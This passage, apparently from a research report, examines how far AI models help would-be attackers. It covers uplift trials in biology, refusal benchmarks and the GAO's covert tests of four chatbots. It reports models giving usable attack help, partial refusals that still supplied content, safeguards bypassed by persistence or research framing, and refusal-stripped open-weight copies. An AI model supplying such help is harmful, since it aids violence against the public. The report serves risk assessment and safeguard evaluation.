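Supporters also argue that open-weight models help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents breached its systems in 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes that systems able to stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because attackers such as ransomware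 crews can change their tactics in a week, faster than defenders such as hospitals can adapt.

The Hugging Face case shows that an open-weight model can help in a real defence, but one company with unusual expertise is a poor guide to what hospitals could do. Papadatos would keep only dangerous capabilities closed, which would preserve many of the benefits if developers could separate those capabilities from the rest. Zhang doubts that they can, because the same skills in biology, chemistry and programming seem to make a model both valuable and dangerous.

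## Measuring uplift in controlled trials

A randomised controlled trial is the most direct way to measure uplift, rather than a model's knowledge. Researchers recruit volunteers, randomly assign each to work with or without AI, and compare how well the two groups do the same task.

If volunteers could choose whether to use AI, those who chose it might also be more skilled or more determined, making it impossible to tell whether the model caused their better results. Random assignment evens out differences in skill and determination on average, although a small trial can still end up with stronger people in one group. The group without AI normally still has internet access, which serves as the baseline.

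Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they set a proxy task, a harmless one that takes similar skills. Well-run trials use blind scoring, in which the markers do not know who used AI, so their expectations can't affect the scores.

The simplest measure of the result is the absolute difference between the two success rates, which is the uplift in percentage points. Another is the risk ratio:

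risk ratio = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI

If 15 of 100 people succeed with AI and 10 of 100 succeed without it, the absolute difference is 5 percentage points and the risk ratio is 1.5. Some researchers instead report an odds ratio, which divides the ratio of successes to failures with AI by the same ratio without it. Here it is (15/85) ÷ (10/90), or about 1.6. When AI raises the success rate, the odds ratio is always larger than the risk ratio, and the gap widens as success becomes more common.

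A trial's result also needs an interval showing how much chance could have affected it. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio in this example runs from about 0.7 to 3.2. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true value. This one includes 1, so the result is compatible with AI making no difference. A 95% credible interval, which comes from Bayesian statistics, has a more direct meaning. Given the data and the statistical model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies inside it.

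### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial in a physical biology laboratory, which took place between June and August 2025. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence. Earlier laboratory studies of this kind had no more than ten participants or were brief.

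Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous questions. Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to choose materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, and could make as many attempts as they liked. The materials were harmless. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

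The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), against five without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. In absolute terms, the same counts give an interval from roughly 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. Only nine of the 153 participants succeeded, and two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher success rate.

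The AI group did better on less demanding measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (79.7% against 62.5%). Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

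Hong and colleagues then fitted a Bayesian model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. They chose this analysis after the trial, when they already knew how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the preregistered comparison. It still provides the best single estimate from the trial, and it suggests that mid-2025 models helped novices modestly in the laboratory.

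This was less help than most experts expected. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Someone who helped to run the trial wrote in a post published by the evaluation organisation METR (2026) that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk, and that the trial settled much of an earlier dispute about how well novices do without AI.

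### Novices at a desk

In the same month, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and other institutions reported much larger gains in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). They tested novices on eight sets of written and programming tasks related to biosecurity. Ten people without a science background worked on written questions for two months, using AI for some tasks and only the internet for others. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one coding task each, either with AI or with only the internet.

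AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly 3.5 times. The published headline that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate uses an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), not the ratio of the two accuracy rates.

On a test of practical virology problems, novices' average score rose from 5.1% without AI to 27.7% with it. Expert virologists without AI had scored 22.2%, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. AI helped on every set of tasks except a long virology exercise, where the internet group averaged 0.58 and the AI group 0.53. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key research paper for this exercise, and they suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage because nobody had to find the paper.

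All the written results come from ten people, however many questions they answered. Each person worked under both conditions, so differences in ability don't distort the comparison, but ten other people might not have gained as much.

### Why the results can both be true

A person answering a written question can submit the model's answer. On many of the tests, the best model working alone outscored novices using AI, for example by 60.5% to 42.2% on one set of laboratory research questions. In a laboratory, someone still has to turn the answer into living cells or correct DNA, which takes tacit knowledge. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), compares the two trials and infers that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

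Physical difficulty explains only part of the gap. Suppose a task has a knowledge step and a manual step, and novices complete the manual step 10% of the time. If AI raises the chance of completing the knowledge step from 20% to 80%, overall success rises from 2% to 8%. The absolute gain is small, but the ratio is four. If AI instead raises the chance of completing the knowledge step from 80% to 95%, overall success rises from 8% to 9.5%, a ratio of about 1.2. A low ratio therefore suggests that the internet group had already found most of the necessary knowledge, or that the model's advice was not good enough.

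The laboratory trial provides evidence for both explanations. More than half of the internet group grew cells, a skill people traditionally learn from a mentor, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong answers about sequences and materials. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group, but was about equally likely to ask for the right ones. Some failures in the laboratory therefore came from bad advice, which better models could correct even if the novices' manual skill did not improve.

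Noise alone does not explain the contrast, because the credible interval in the laboratory trial extends only to 2.62, well below the ratio of about 3.5 for the written tasks. But the laboratory ratio describes a task that took days or weeks, while the written ratio describes a single question. Using the larger ratio for a whole attack in a threat model would mean assuming that AI helps as much with the physical steps as with the written ones.

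### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size. A trial with low power will often miss a real effect, so a result that is "not significant" may say more about the number of participants than about AI. For a conventional test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

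where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%,

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 431

This is about 860 people in total. With 77 people per group, as in Hong and colleagues' trial, the same method would detect such a doubling only about one time in five.

Hong and colleagues had planned for a much larger effect. Their pilot work suggested that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, and about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. They later calculated that, because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3.

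The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that average, a trial with 860 people would cost nearly $11 million. The actual cost would probably be lower, because most of the costs are fixed, according to METR's post, which also argues that a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. Researchers can also gain statistical power by recording how far people get instead of only whether they finish, as Hong and colleagues did with their 22 steps. Partial progress is harder to interpret, though, because someone can get further through an attack chain and still fail to complete the attack.

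### Trials with newer models

The participants in the laboratory trial started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 arrived on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived four days before the end. METR counts four frontier models that appeared during the trial, and suggests running large trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that developers run on each model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Models have improved a great deal since the trial, so its results are best read as a measurement of mid-2025 AI.

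The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the AI company Reflection published in November 2026, describes a more recent but much smaller trial. Ten novices used Reflection's Beam model to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and ten used Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. Two people earned all of the Kimi group's points, so a different pair of recruits could have produced a very different result.

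This trial had no group working with the internet alone, so it measured marginal risk rather than uplift. It gives some reason to think that Beam adds little for novices who can already download Kimi K3, but it cannot show how much more either model helps than the internet alone. An advantage of the design is that Reflection could hide the models' names from participants. In an ordinary uplift trial, participants always know whether they have AI, which may affect how hard they try. Reflection reports that laboratory trials with more capable models are at an early stage.

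Evidence from outside biology is thinner. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares one novice equipped with an AI hacking system with participants in a hacking competition. The novice was also a researcher on the project and had worked as a systems engineer. The study has one main subject, who made no attempt without AI, so it can suggest what is possible but can't measure uplift.

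### Earlier trials with cells and pairs

The laboratory trial tested individuals, and Hong and colleagues isolated them by blocking email and messaging in both groups and letting participants read online forums but not post. The participants were therefore more isolated than most real lone attackers.

Some of the earliest trials had used small groups instead. In January 2024 RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study in which researchers played attackers planning a biological attack. They worked in 12 cells of three people, divided among four scenarios. For each scenario, one cell had only the internet and two also had an AI model from the summer of 2023. Each cell had seven weeks to write its plan, and each member could work on it for up to 80 hours.

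Four biology experts and four security experts rated every plan from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues then combined the two ratings:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

An attack needs both biology and operations to work, so the formula penalises a plan that is strong in one and unworkable in the other. A plan that scored 9 for biology and 1 for operations would get 3, although its ordinary average is 5. Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in viability between plans written with and without AI.

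The study included three extra cells, all with access to AI. Two lacked substantial experience with AI or biology, and the third knew AI well but lacked biological and operational experience. None of these cells worked without AI, so the study could not measure whether AI helps unskilled cells more than skilled ones.

The study involved 45 people but produced only 15 plans, and its statistical power depends on the number of plans because members of a cell share ideas and mistakes. Four plans came from cells without AI and 11 from cells with it. By the method used above, a comparison that small has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 1.6 times the standard deviation, the typical spread between plans' scores. Mouton and colleagues thought that differences between the cells' members probably affected the scores much more than access to AI did. The result makes a very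 large benefit from 2023 models unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.

Meta tested its open-weight Llama 3 models by giving pairs of people six hours to write a fictitious plan for a biological or chemical attack, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Some pairs had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience. Control pairs had the internet, while the rest also had Llama 3 with search and programming tools. Meta found no significant uplift. A review from the end of that year, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), reached the same conclusion about every study it covered that compared AI with the internet.

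| Trial | Who worked together | AI group compared with | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | Three people | Internet only | Written attack plan | No significant difference |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024 | Two people | Internet only | Written attack plan | No significant difference |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Nobody | Internet only | Three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
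| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Nobody | Internet only | Written and coding tasks | Over 17% with AI, about 5% without |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026 | Nobody | Another AI model | Written plan | Average 0.4 with Beam, 6.6 with Kimi K3 |

None of these trials varied the number of people who worked together, so they can't show whether AI helps individuals more than groups. Comparing one trial with another can't show it either, because the models, tasks and participants all differ. This matters for developers' policies because one from Meta, quoted in Zhang's taxonomy of threat actors, refers to "small cells of low or moderate skill actors", and a trial with isolated individuals provides little evidence about such cells.

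### The missing experiment

The missing experiment would assign people at random to work alone or in a team, and assign each individual or team at random to have AI or only the internet. This gives four conditions. The quantity of interest is the interaction:

interaction = (team gain from AI) − (solo gain from AI)

If it is negative, AI helps individuals more and is a substitute for organisation. If it is positive, AI helps teams more and is a complement. Here are some invented scores, on a scale from 0 to 100:

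| | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 30 | 45 | 15 |
| Team of three | 50 | 60 | 10 |

The interaction is 10 − 15 = −5, so AI is a substitute here. If teams with AI had scored 72 instead of 60, their gain would have been 22 and the interaction +7, which would make AI a complement.

AI could bring a lone attacker close to what a cell used to achieve while leaving him further behind cells that also use it. In both versions of the example, a person with AI scores 45 and a team without it scores 50, so AI closes three-quarters of the original 20-point gap. But in the second version, the team also has AI, and the gap grows to 27 points. For someone defending a target, the lone attacker's absolute ability may matter more than how he compares with a cell.

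Absolute gains and ratios can lead to different conclusions, as they did for the lone actor and the cell in the illustrative model, so researchers should choose which to use before they see the results. They also need a task hard enough that teams without AI score well below 100. Otherwise, the teams' lack of room to improve would make AI look like a substitute.

Existing trials give mixed hints about whether AI helps teams more than individuals. In laboratory work, AI gave novices wrong advice about DNA. A teammate with some training might have caught the errors, which would make AI more useful to a team. In desk-based tasks, the best models often did better alone than with a novice's help, so extra people might have added little.

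A team of three also has three times as much labour as one person, and a simple comparison would not separate this from the benefits of cooperation. One remedy is to compare the team's result with the best result from three people who worked separately. Any remaining advantage for the team would come from sharing knowledge and dividing up the work. A fifth condition could give an individual an experienced adviser by text message, to compare a chatbot directly with the kind of remote mentor described in GovAI's report.

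The experiment would need many participants because an interaction is a difference between two differences, each with its own uncertainty. With n individuals or teams in each condition, the same standard of 80% power requires roughly

n = 7.84 × 4 × SD² ÷ interaction²

where SD is the standard deviation of scores within a condition. If that is 20 points, detecting the invented interaction of −5 takes about 500 individuals or teams per condition. With teams of three, that comes to about 4,000 people, or 26 times as many as in the laboratory trial. An interaction of 10 points would need about 1,000 people. An experiment of this size might be feasible with a written or programming task that takes a day, but hardly with eight weeks in a laboratory.

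### From volunteers to attackers

Even a perfectly run trial tests volunteers in a safe setting, and some differences from a real attack would make it overestimate uplift. Participants without AI had nobody to ask for help, whereas many real lone attackers do. The laboratory trial also removed the models' safety classifiers, which fairly approximates an altered private copy but may overstate what an attacker can get from a hosted model.

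Other differences have the opposite effect, or an unknown one. About four-fifths of the people in the laboratory trial were undergraduates, and half studied biological sciences, so they may have managed better without AI than a typical attacker would. They were also paid by the hour, and someone with a strong motive might persist longer. Neither trial from February 2026 showed how an experienced specialist would use AI. According to METR's post, trials with teams of experts are likely to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

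Proxy tasks also leave out parts of the attack chain. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and every material, and their participants practised the stages separately without ever combining them. Acquiring the materials may be the main obstacle for a real attacker. Participants also have no fear of arrest, so they can make mistakes openly and try again the next day. These trials therefore cannot test GovAI's view that a chatbot could make a plotter harder to detect.

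For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about the problems of running such trials. The solutions they describe include shared libraries of standard tasks, and testing systems that keep a record of versions. Standard tasks would make it easier to compare a trial from 2025 with one from 2027, but they would not make volunteers behave more like attackers.

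Short trials also don't measure what people could learn with more time. Participants in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in how to use AI and could not study the tasks outside their sessions. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. Better use of AI might have helped them, but participants who used it more heavily or uploaded more pictures were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. An attacker with a year to prepare could learn much more about the task and the model. Teams in a short trial would also consist of strangers. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that members of a weapons programme need to work together for a long time before they can pass on their skills, so an interaction measured among strangers might not hold for an established group.

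## Tests of what chatbots supply to a would-be attacker

Controlled trials are slow and expensive, so testers often send a chatbot the kinds of requests an attacker might send and grade the replies instead. This can show whether the model gives harmful help and, if the graders know the subject, how good that help is. But nobody has to act on the replies, and usually nobody attempts the same task without AI, so these tests don't show what an attacker could achieve with the model.

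### Why a refusal rate does not measure uplift

In an invented example, an attack has four easy steps and one hard one. Without AI, the attacker has a 90% chance of completing each easy step and a 5% chance of completing the hard one. Testers send two models the same 100 requests, 20 about each step.

Model A refuses 10 requests. Its answers raise the attacker's chance of success at each easy step to 0.95, but none of its help on the hard step works. Model B refuses 90 requests, including every one about an easy step. The ten it answers are all about the hard step, and those answers raise the attacker's chance there to 0.5.

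| Model | Refusal rate | Each easy step | Hard step | Chance of success | Uplift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.9 | 0.05 | 3.3% | – |
| Model A | 10% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 4.1% | 0.8 |
| Model B | 90% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 32.8% | 29.5 |

Model B's refusal rate makes it look far safer, but it gives about 37 times as much uplift. Developers try to avoid this pattern by training models hardest against the most dangerous requests, but an average refusal rate over all requests can't show whether they have succeeded.

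A refusal also stops only one request. If a model refused 80% of requests at random, someone who asked ten times would get at least one answer 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Real models don't refuse at random, so someone who rewords a question may keep failing for the same reason. With a hosted model, each attempt also gives the provider another chance to notice them.

### The Tech Against Terrorism benchmark

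Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (1 July 2026) reports the results of a benchmark for terrorist misuse of AI. The London non-profit sent 27 models almost 2,500 prompts in total, based on real terrorist uses of AI. Around a third of the replies gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds.

The organisation's director describes the scoring in *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026). The testers used software to run equivalent web searches and gather what a competent person could find in a similar time, then graded how much the model's reply added. Models fully refused 57% of requests. In another 15%, they began with a refusal but then supplied the content, so a count based only on refusal wording would have wrongly included these as refusals. About three-quarters of the replies that were not full refusals contained useful help, assuming that none of the full refusals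 did.

For explosives and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public information. Nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on.

The search comparison makes the benchmark more informative than a refusal rate alone. However, Hadley defines uplift as the difference a model makes to the information a person receives. That difference may not change what the person can do, because he may still lack the materials or the manual skill. The automated search is also an imperfect measure of what a person could find without the model. A novice who doesn't know what to look for might find less, while someone with months to read and acquaintances to ask might find more. The result therefore doesn't show that a third of attackers would do better with AI.

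The testers sent each prompt once, in English, with no follow-up, even after a refusal. Hadley therefore treats every figure as a lower bound. This is reasonable for the models' willingness to answer, since a persistent user would probably get more out of them. It doesn't hold for uplift, because a reply that graders consider useful may not help the person who receives it.

The testers also varied the stated reason for a request while keeping its technical content the same. The models complied 17% of the time when the stated purpose was harmful and 42% when it was research. Hadley concludes that most safeguards depend too heavily on what users say they intend. Developers may have intended some of the increase, though, because they want models to help real researchers, who ask such questions.

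Refusals varied widely by subject. Models refused roughly 80% of requests about explosives, but only around a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. The low refusal rate for knives probably matters least, since a stabbing takes little expertise. Models also complied with roughly two-thirds of requests in a group that included operational security, the practice of keeping a plot secret. GovAI has argued that AI could make plotters harder to detect, which makes that result more troubling. The pilot covered only 26 of about 150 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list, so other gaps may exist.

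### Comparing unequal models

Of the 27 models, 23 were open-weight and only four were closed, and they ranged in size from seven billion parameters to developers' largest models. A small model that answers a dangerous question badly counts as complying, just as a large model that answers it well does. A ranking by compliance therefore reflects differences in the models' size and age as well as their developers' safety work.

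Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic's Claude ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. Two models from the French company Mistral ranked near the bottom. Tech Against Terrorism infers that whether a model was open or closed did not explain how well it did. The test included only four closed models, too few to check this well, and the comparison applies to an open-weight model only while it still has its safeguards.

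Chance also affects the ranking. Each model gave about 92 replies on average. If the replies were independent, a compliance rate of one-third would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so models ranked close together may not really differ.

Two altered copies of other companies' open-weight models also ranked near the bottom. Third parties had removed the models' refusals and posted the copies on mainstream download sites. One complied with 89% of requests and the other with all of them. Leaving these two out would reduce the overall compliance rate only from 43% to about 39%, assuming that every model received the same number of prompts and that anything short of a full refusal counts as compliance.

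The rates of 89% and 100% measure willingness to comply, and Hadley notes that removing refusals can make a model perform worse. Researchers have removed refusals from the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, but Hadley found no public evidence on whether the newest and largest models would resist this removal. He wants developers to attack their own safeguards before they publish weights, and to report the results. He knew of no major release that had included such a test, although OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss in 2025 was at least similar.

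### Covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office

In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for the US Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Unlike the benchmark's testers, who gave up after one question, they kept asking questions. The GAO published the results on 18 November, in a report dated 16 October.

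According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO investigators chose four platforms using surveys and web traffic. They randomly assigned two to a scenario about an attack meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two to one about an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. The investigators met some resistance from all four platforms but got past it and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. The GAO withheld the prompts and methods, and did not say which platform produced which plan.

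The GAO judged the plans "largely viable" after consulting experts, doing its own research and visiting the sites. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports several errors in them, including inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and a date that didn't match a scheduled event. An attacker could discover some of these errors by visiting the site, but someone might notice him. The GAO altered some of its checks for safety and did not test every instruction. It assessed whether the information could help with planning and did not claim that an attack would succeed.

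One platform suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the GAO could not tell whether these were safety measures or errors. Suspending an account or deleting chats afterwards gives little protection, because an attacker may already have copied the replies.

The tests also show that a model can do well on a benchmark and still help someone who keeps trying. In an earlier test of ten chatbots by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, described by ASIS International, Claude was one of only two that refused more than half the time, and it was among the safest in Tech Against Terrorism's ranking. The GAO's investigators still obtained a plan from it. The three tests may have used different versions of Claude, but the first two also measured how often models helped, whereas the GAO tested whether a persistent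 user could get what he wanted.

### The companies' objections

Anthropic's main objection was that the GAO had not measured uplift because it had no comparison without AI, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful, but that measuring any gain in speed was outside its investigation's scope. The objection is correct, because investigators with the same experience and 12 hours of ordinary searching might have produced a worse plan or one just as good. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) claims that the chatbots did in hours what would normally take weeks or months, but the tests provide no evidence for this.

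Anthropic also objected that there were too few trials, and the GAO agreed. With one test per platform, the four successes are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 40%. The results also cannot be used to rank the platforms, because they faced different scenarios. A single failure is still enough to show that the safeguards can fail. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). The company said it could not verify the GAO's findings and asked for more detail so that it could reproduce them.

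OpenAI argued that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT supplied from what the investigators already knew or found elsewhere. The investigators had drawn on outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. The GAO replied by pointing to its description of its methods and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information an attacker could use. That may be true, but readers still can't tell how much of each plan came from the model. The investigators were also professionals who could ask specialists to check the results, which makes them more like a cell with expert contacts than an isolated novice. The GAO said the time needed could vary with the user's experience.

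All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI later reran on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the requests that had produced 325 replies, and reported that the model generally refused more often or gave safer alternatives. Nobody independently verified this. Even if it is accurate, the rerun was an easier test for the model than the original, because an attacker would change his questions when the old ones failed.

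OpenAI also identified three replies that fell short of its policies and said the newer model refused the requests that had produced them. If those three were among the 325 it reviewed, they made up less than 1% of the total. Kevin Walsh, who directed the work for the GAO, gave a similar account of a company he did not name. Its representatives classed a third of the responses to more than 300 prompts as harmless answers, a third as refusals and a third as redirections towards something safer. Walsh replied that the investigators had still got the information they wanted. His point holds whether or not the company was OpenAI, because a plan can depend on only a few replies.

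SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, objected to the GAO's use of paid accounts based in the United States, which the company considers lower-risk than free or foreign accounts and moderates differently. The results may overstate what users of other accounts could get from Grok, though an attacker in the United States could buy the same kind of account.

### Anthropic's tests of military tasks

Some tests measure only how well a model can do a harmful task, leaving aside whether it would agree to. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tests the company's own models and several open-weight ones on finding people from fragments of information and on writing software for conventional weapons.

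In one task, models estimated where photographs were taken. The best model had a median error of 37 km across 6,000 photographs. Anthropic compared this with results from an online geography game, in which the strongest group of players had a median error of 151 km. The comparison is rough because the players saw different images and could look around the scene. It is also between a model working alone and people working without it, so it does not measure uplift.

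In the weapons tests, which were run entirely in simulation, models wrote flight software for a small drone and revised it using feedback from each attempt. The best model succeeded in 80% of attempts in the easiest setting but only 20% across all nine settings, and no model could reliably handle the hardest ones. Anthropic accepts that nothing replaces testing real hardware, and that materials and manufacturing equipment remain important constraints. It argues that the simulations are still useful for tracking progress because stronger models pass tests that weaker ones fail.

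Anthropic has introduced filters to block this kind of misuse on its own platform, so its models' scores overstate what a customer could get from them. The scores for open-weight models are closer to what someone with a private copy could get. The open-weight Kimi K3 succeeded in only 1.6% of the drone attempts across all settings. It was much closer to the best model at estimating where people lived from their posts, with a median error of 26 km compared with 20 km. A single figure for how far open-weight models lag would hide this difference.

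The opposite kind of test measures a model's willingness to help but not its skill. IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* (2026) describes one by the evaluation firm Vals, which counted how often models marked a possible military target in drone images but did not measure whether they marked it correctly.

Anthropic argues that the cost of skilled analysts has protected many people from being found, since much of the necessary data is already public or cheap to buy. If models do the analysts' work, individuals and small groups could attempt searches they could not manage before, and well-resourced organisations could make fuller use of data they already hold. AI could therefore substitute for organisation or complement it. Anthropic's scores cannot show which, because the models worked without human partners.

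## Recorded use in attacks, plots and armed groups

Unlike tests of what a chatbot will supply, recorded cases show what attackers have asked for and what they did with the answers. In 2025 Jonathan Hall, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, said that without more evidence of its use, the threat from generative AI was "purely theoretical", according to Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’*. He expected any gains to be small, and to matter more to lone attackers than to organised groups. A chatbot could give a lone attacker technical advice that would otherwise have to come from a specialist. There are now enough cases to compare with Hall's prediction, although the kinds of evidence for them differ widely.

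### Why the counts differ

In a 2026 analysis, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, counted 12 incidents of AI use involving 15 people. If each incident involved at least one person, at least nine involved only one. Six of the incidents were completed attacks, which killed 12 people in total, and six were foiled plots. Eleven of the 12 incidents have happened since the start of 2025.

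Tech Against Terrorism has a longer list, with at least 30 cases and more than 70 deaths by July 2026, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). The lists differ largely because they count different kinds of incidents. Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026) describes a list that covers terrorism, violent extremism and mass violence. Mass violence can include a school shooting with no political aim, which a stricter list of terrorist incidents would leave out.

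A few deadly attacks can greatly change the totals. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) quotes a report by Steven Stalinsky of the Middle East Media Research Institute that includes the New Orleans attack of 1 January 2025. The attacker, who killed 14 people, had used AI-enabled smart glasses while preparing and carrying out the attack. ICCT's total of 12 deaths can't include New Orleans. It also can't include both the Red Fort bombing in Delhi, which killed at least 12 people, and the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which killed eight according to Euronews (2026). A list that included all three attacks would count at least 34 deaths.

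Analysts also have to decide what counts as using AI. Smart glasses can record video without using an AI model, so the New Orleans attacker may have gained no more from them than from a small camera. DW mentions that the man suspected of starting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles had generated images with AI. The images may be evidence of his state of mind, but they would not have helped him start a fire.

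A case can enter a database before a court has examined it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, runs a monitor of AI incidents that draws on news reports. Its entry *Montreal Minor Arrested for Allegedly Using AI to Plan School Attack* (2026) records the arrest of a young person after a tip from the FBI. The suspect had allegedly used AI to plan the attack and posted threats on the messaging service Telegram. The monitor classified the case from a news article's description of the suspect, and labels its own summary as AI-generated. The entry records an allegation, but it can't show how far the plan had got or what AI contributed to it.

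### Cases on the ladder

The table places the better-documented cases on the ladder of connection. The last column gives a judgement on whether the attacker could have done much the same without AI.

| Step | Case | Reported use of AI | Did the attack depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated individual, or individual in an online milieu | Las Vegas, January 2025 | Questions about explosives and avoiding the police | Probably not |
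| Isolated individual, or individual in an online milieu | Tira, Israel, March 2025 | Questions before a knife attack | Very unlikely |
| Isolated individual, or individual in an online milieu | Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Months of work on a manifesto and a plan | Unlikely for the stabbing, less clear for the decision to attack |
| Individual coached remotely | No well-documented case | – | – |
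| Autonomous cell | Red Fort, Delhi, November 2025 | Technical research by the cell's engineer | Unclear, since he also used YouTube |
| Directed by an organisation | Boko Haram, from 2023 | Weapons, tactics, security and reviews of attacks | Probably not for most attacks |
| Directed by an organisation | Northern Yemen, disclosed September 2026 | Writing software for rockets and missiles | Unclear for the software, unlikely for the wider programme |

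The table combines the two lowest steps because public reports seldom give enough information to separate them. Police can recover a suspect's questions to a chatbot from his phone, but reconstructing his friendships takes longer. Pantucci warned that first accounts of an attack often make the attacker look more isolated than he was. A striking chat log could make this worse by drawing attention away from the people he knew. The Montreal suspect at least had an audience on Telegram.

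### People acting alone

On the same day as the New Orleans attack, Matthew Livelsberger parked a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas and shot himself just before explosives in it went off. Nobody else died. ASIS International reports that he had used ChatGPT to find guidance on explosives and on evading law enforcement. Livelsberger was a serving soldier in the US Army's Special Forces, so he was probably much more capable to begin with than a typical lone attacker. ChatGPT may have saved him time, but he probably could have attacked without it.

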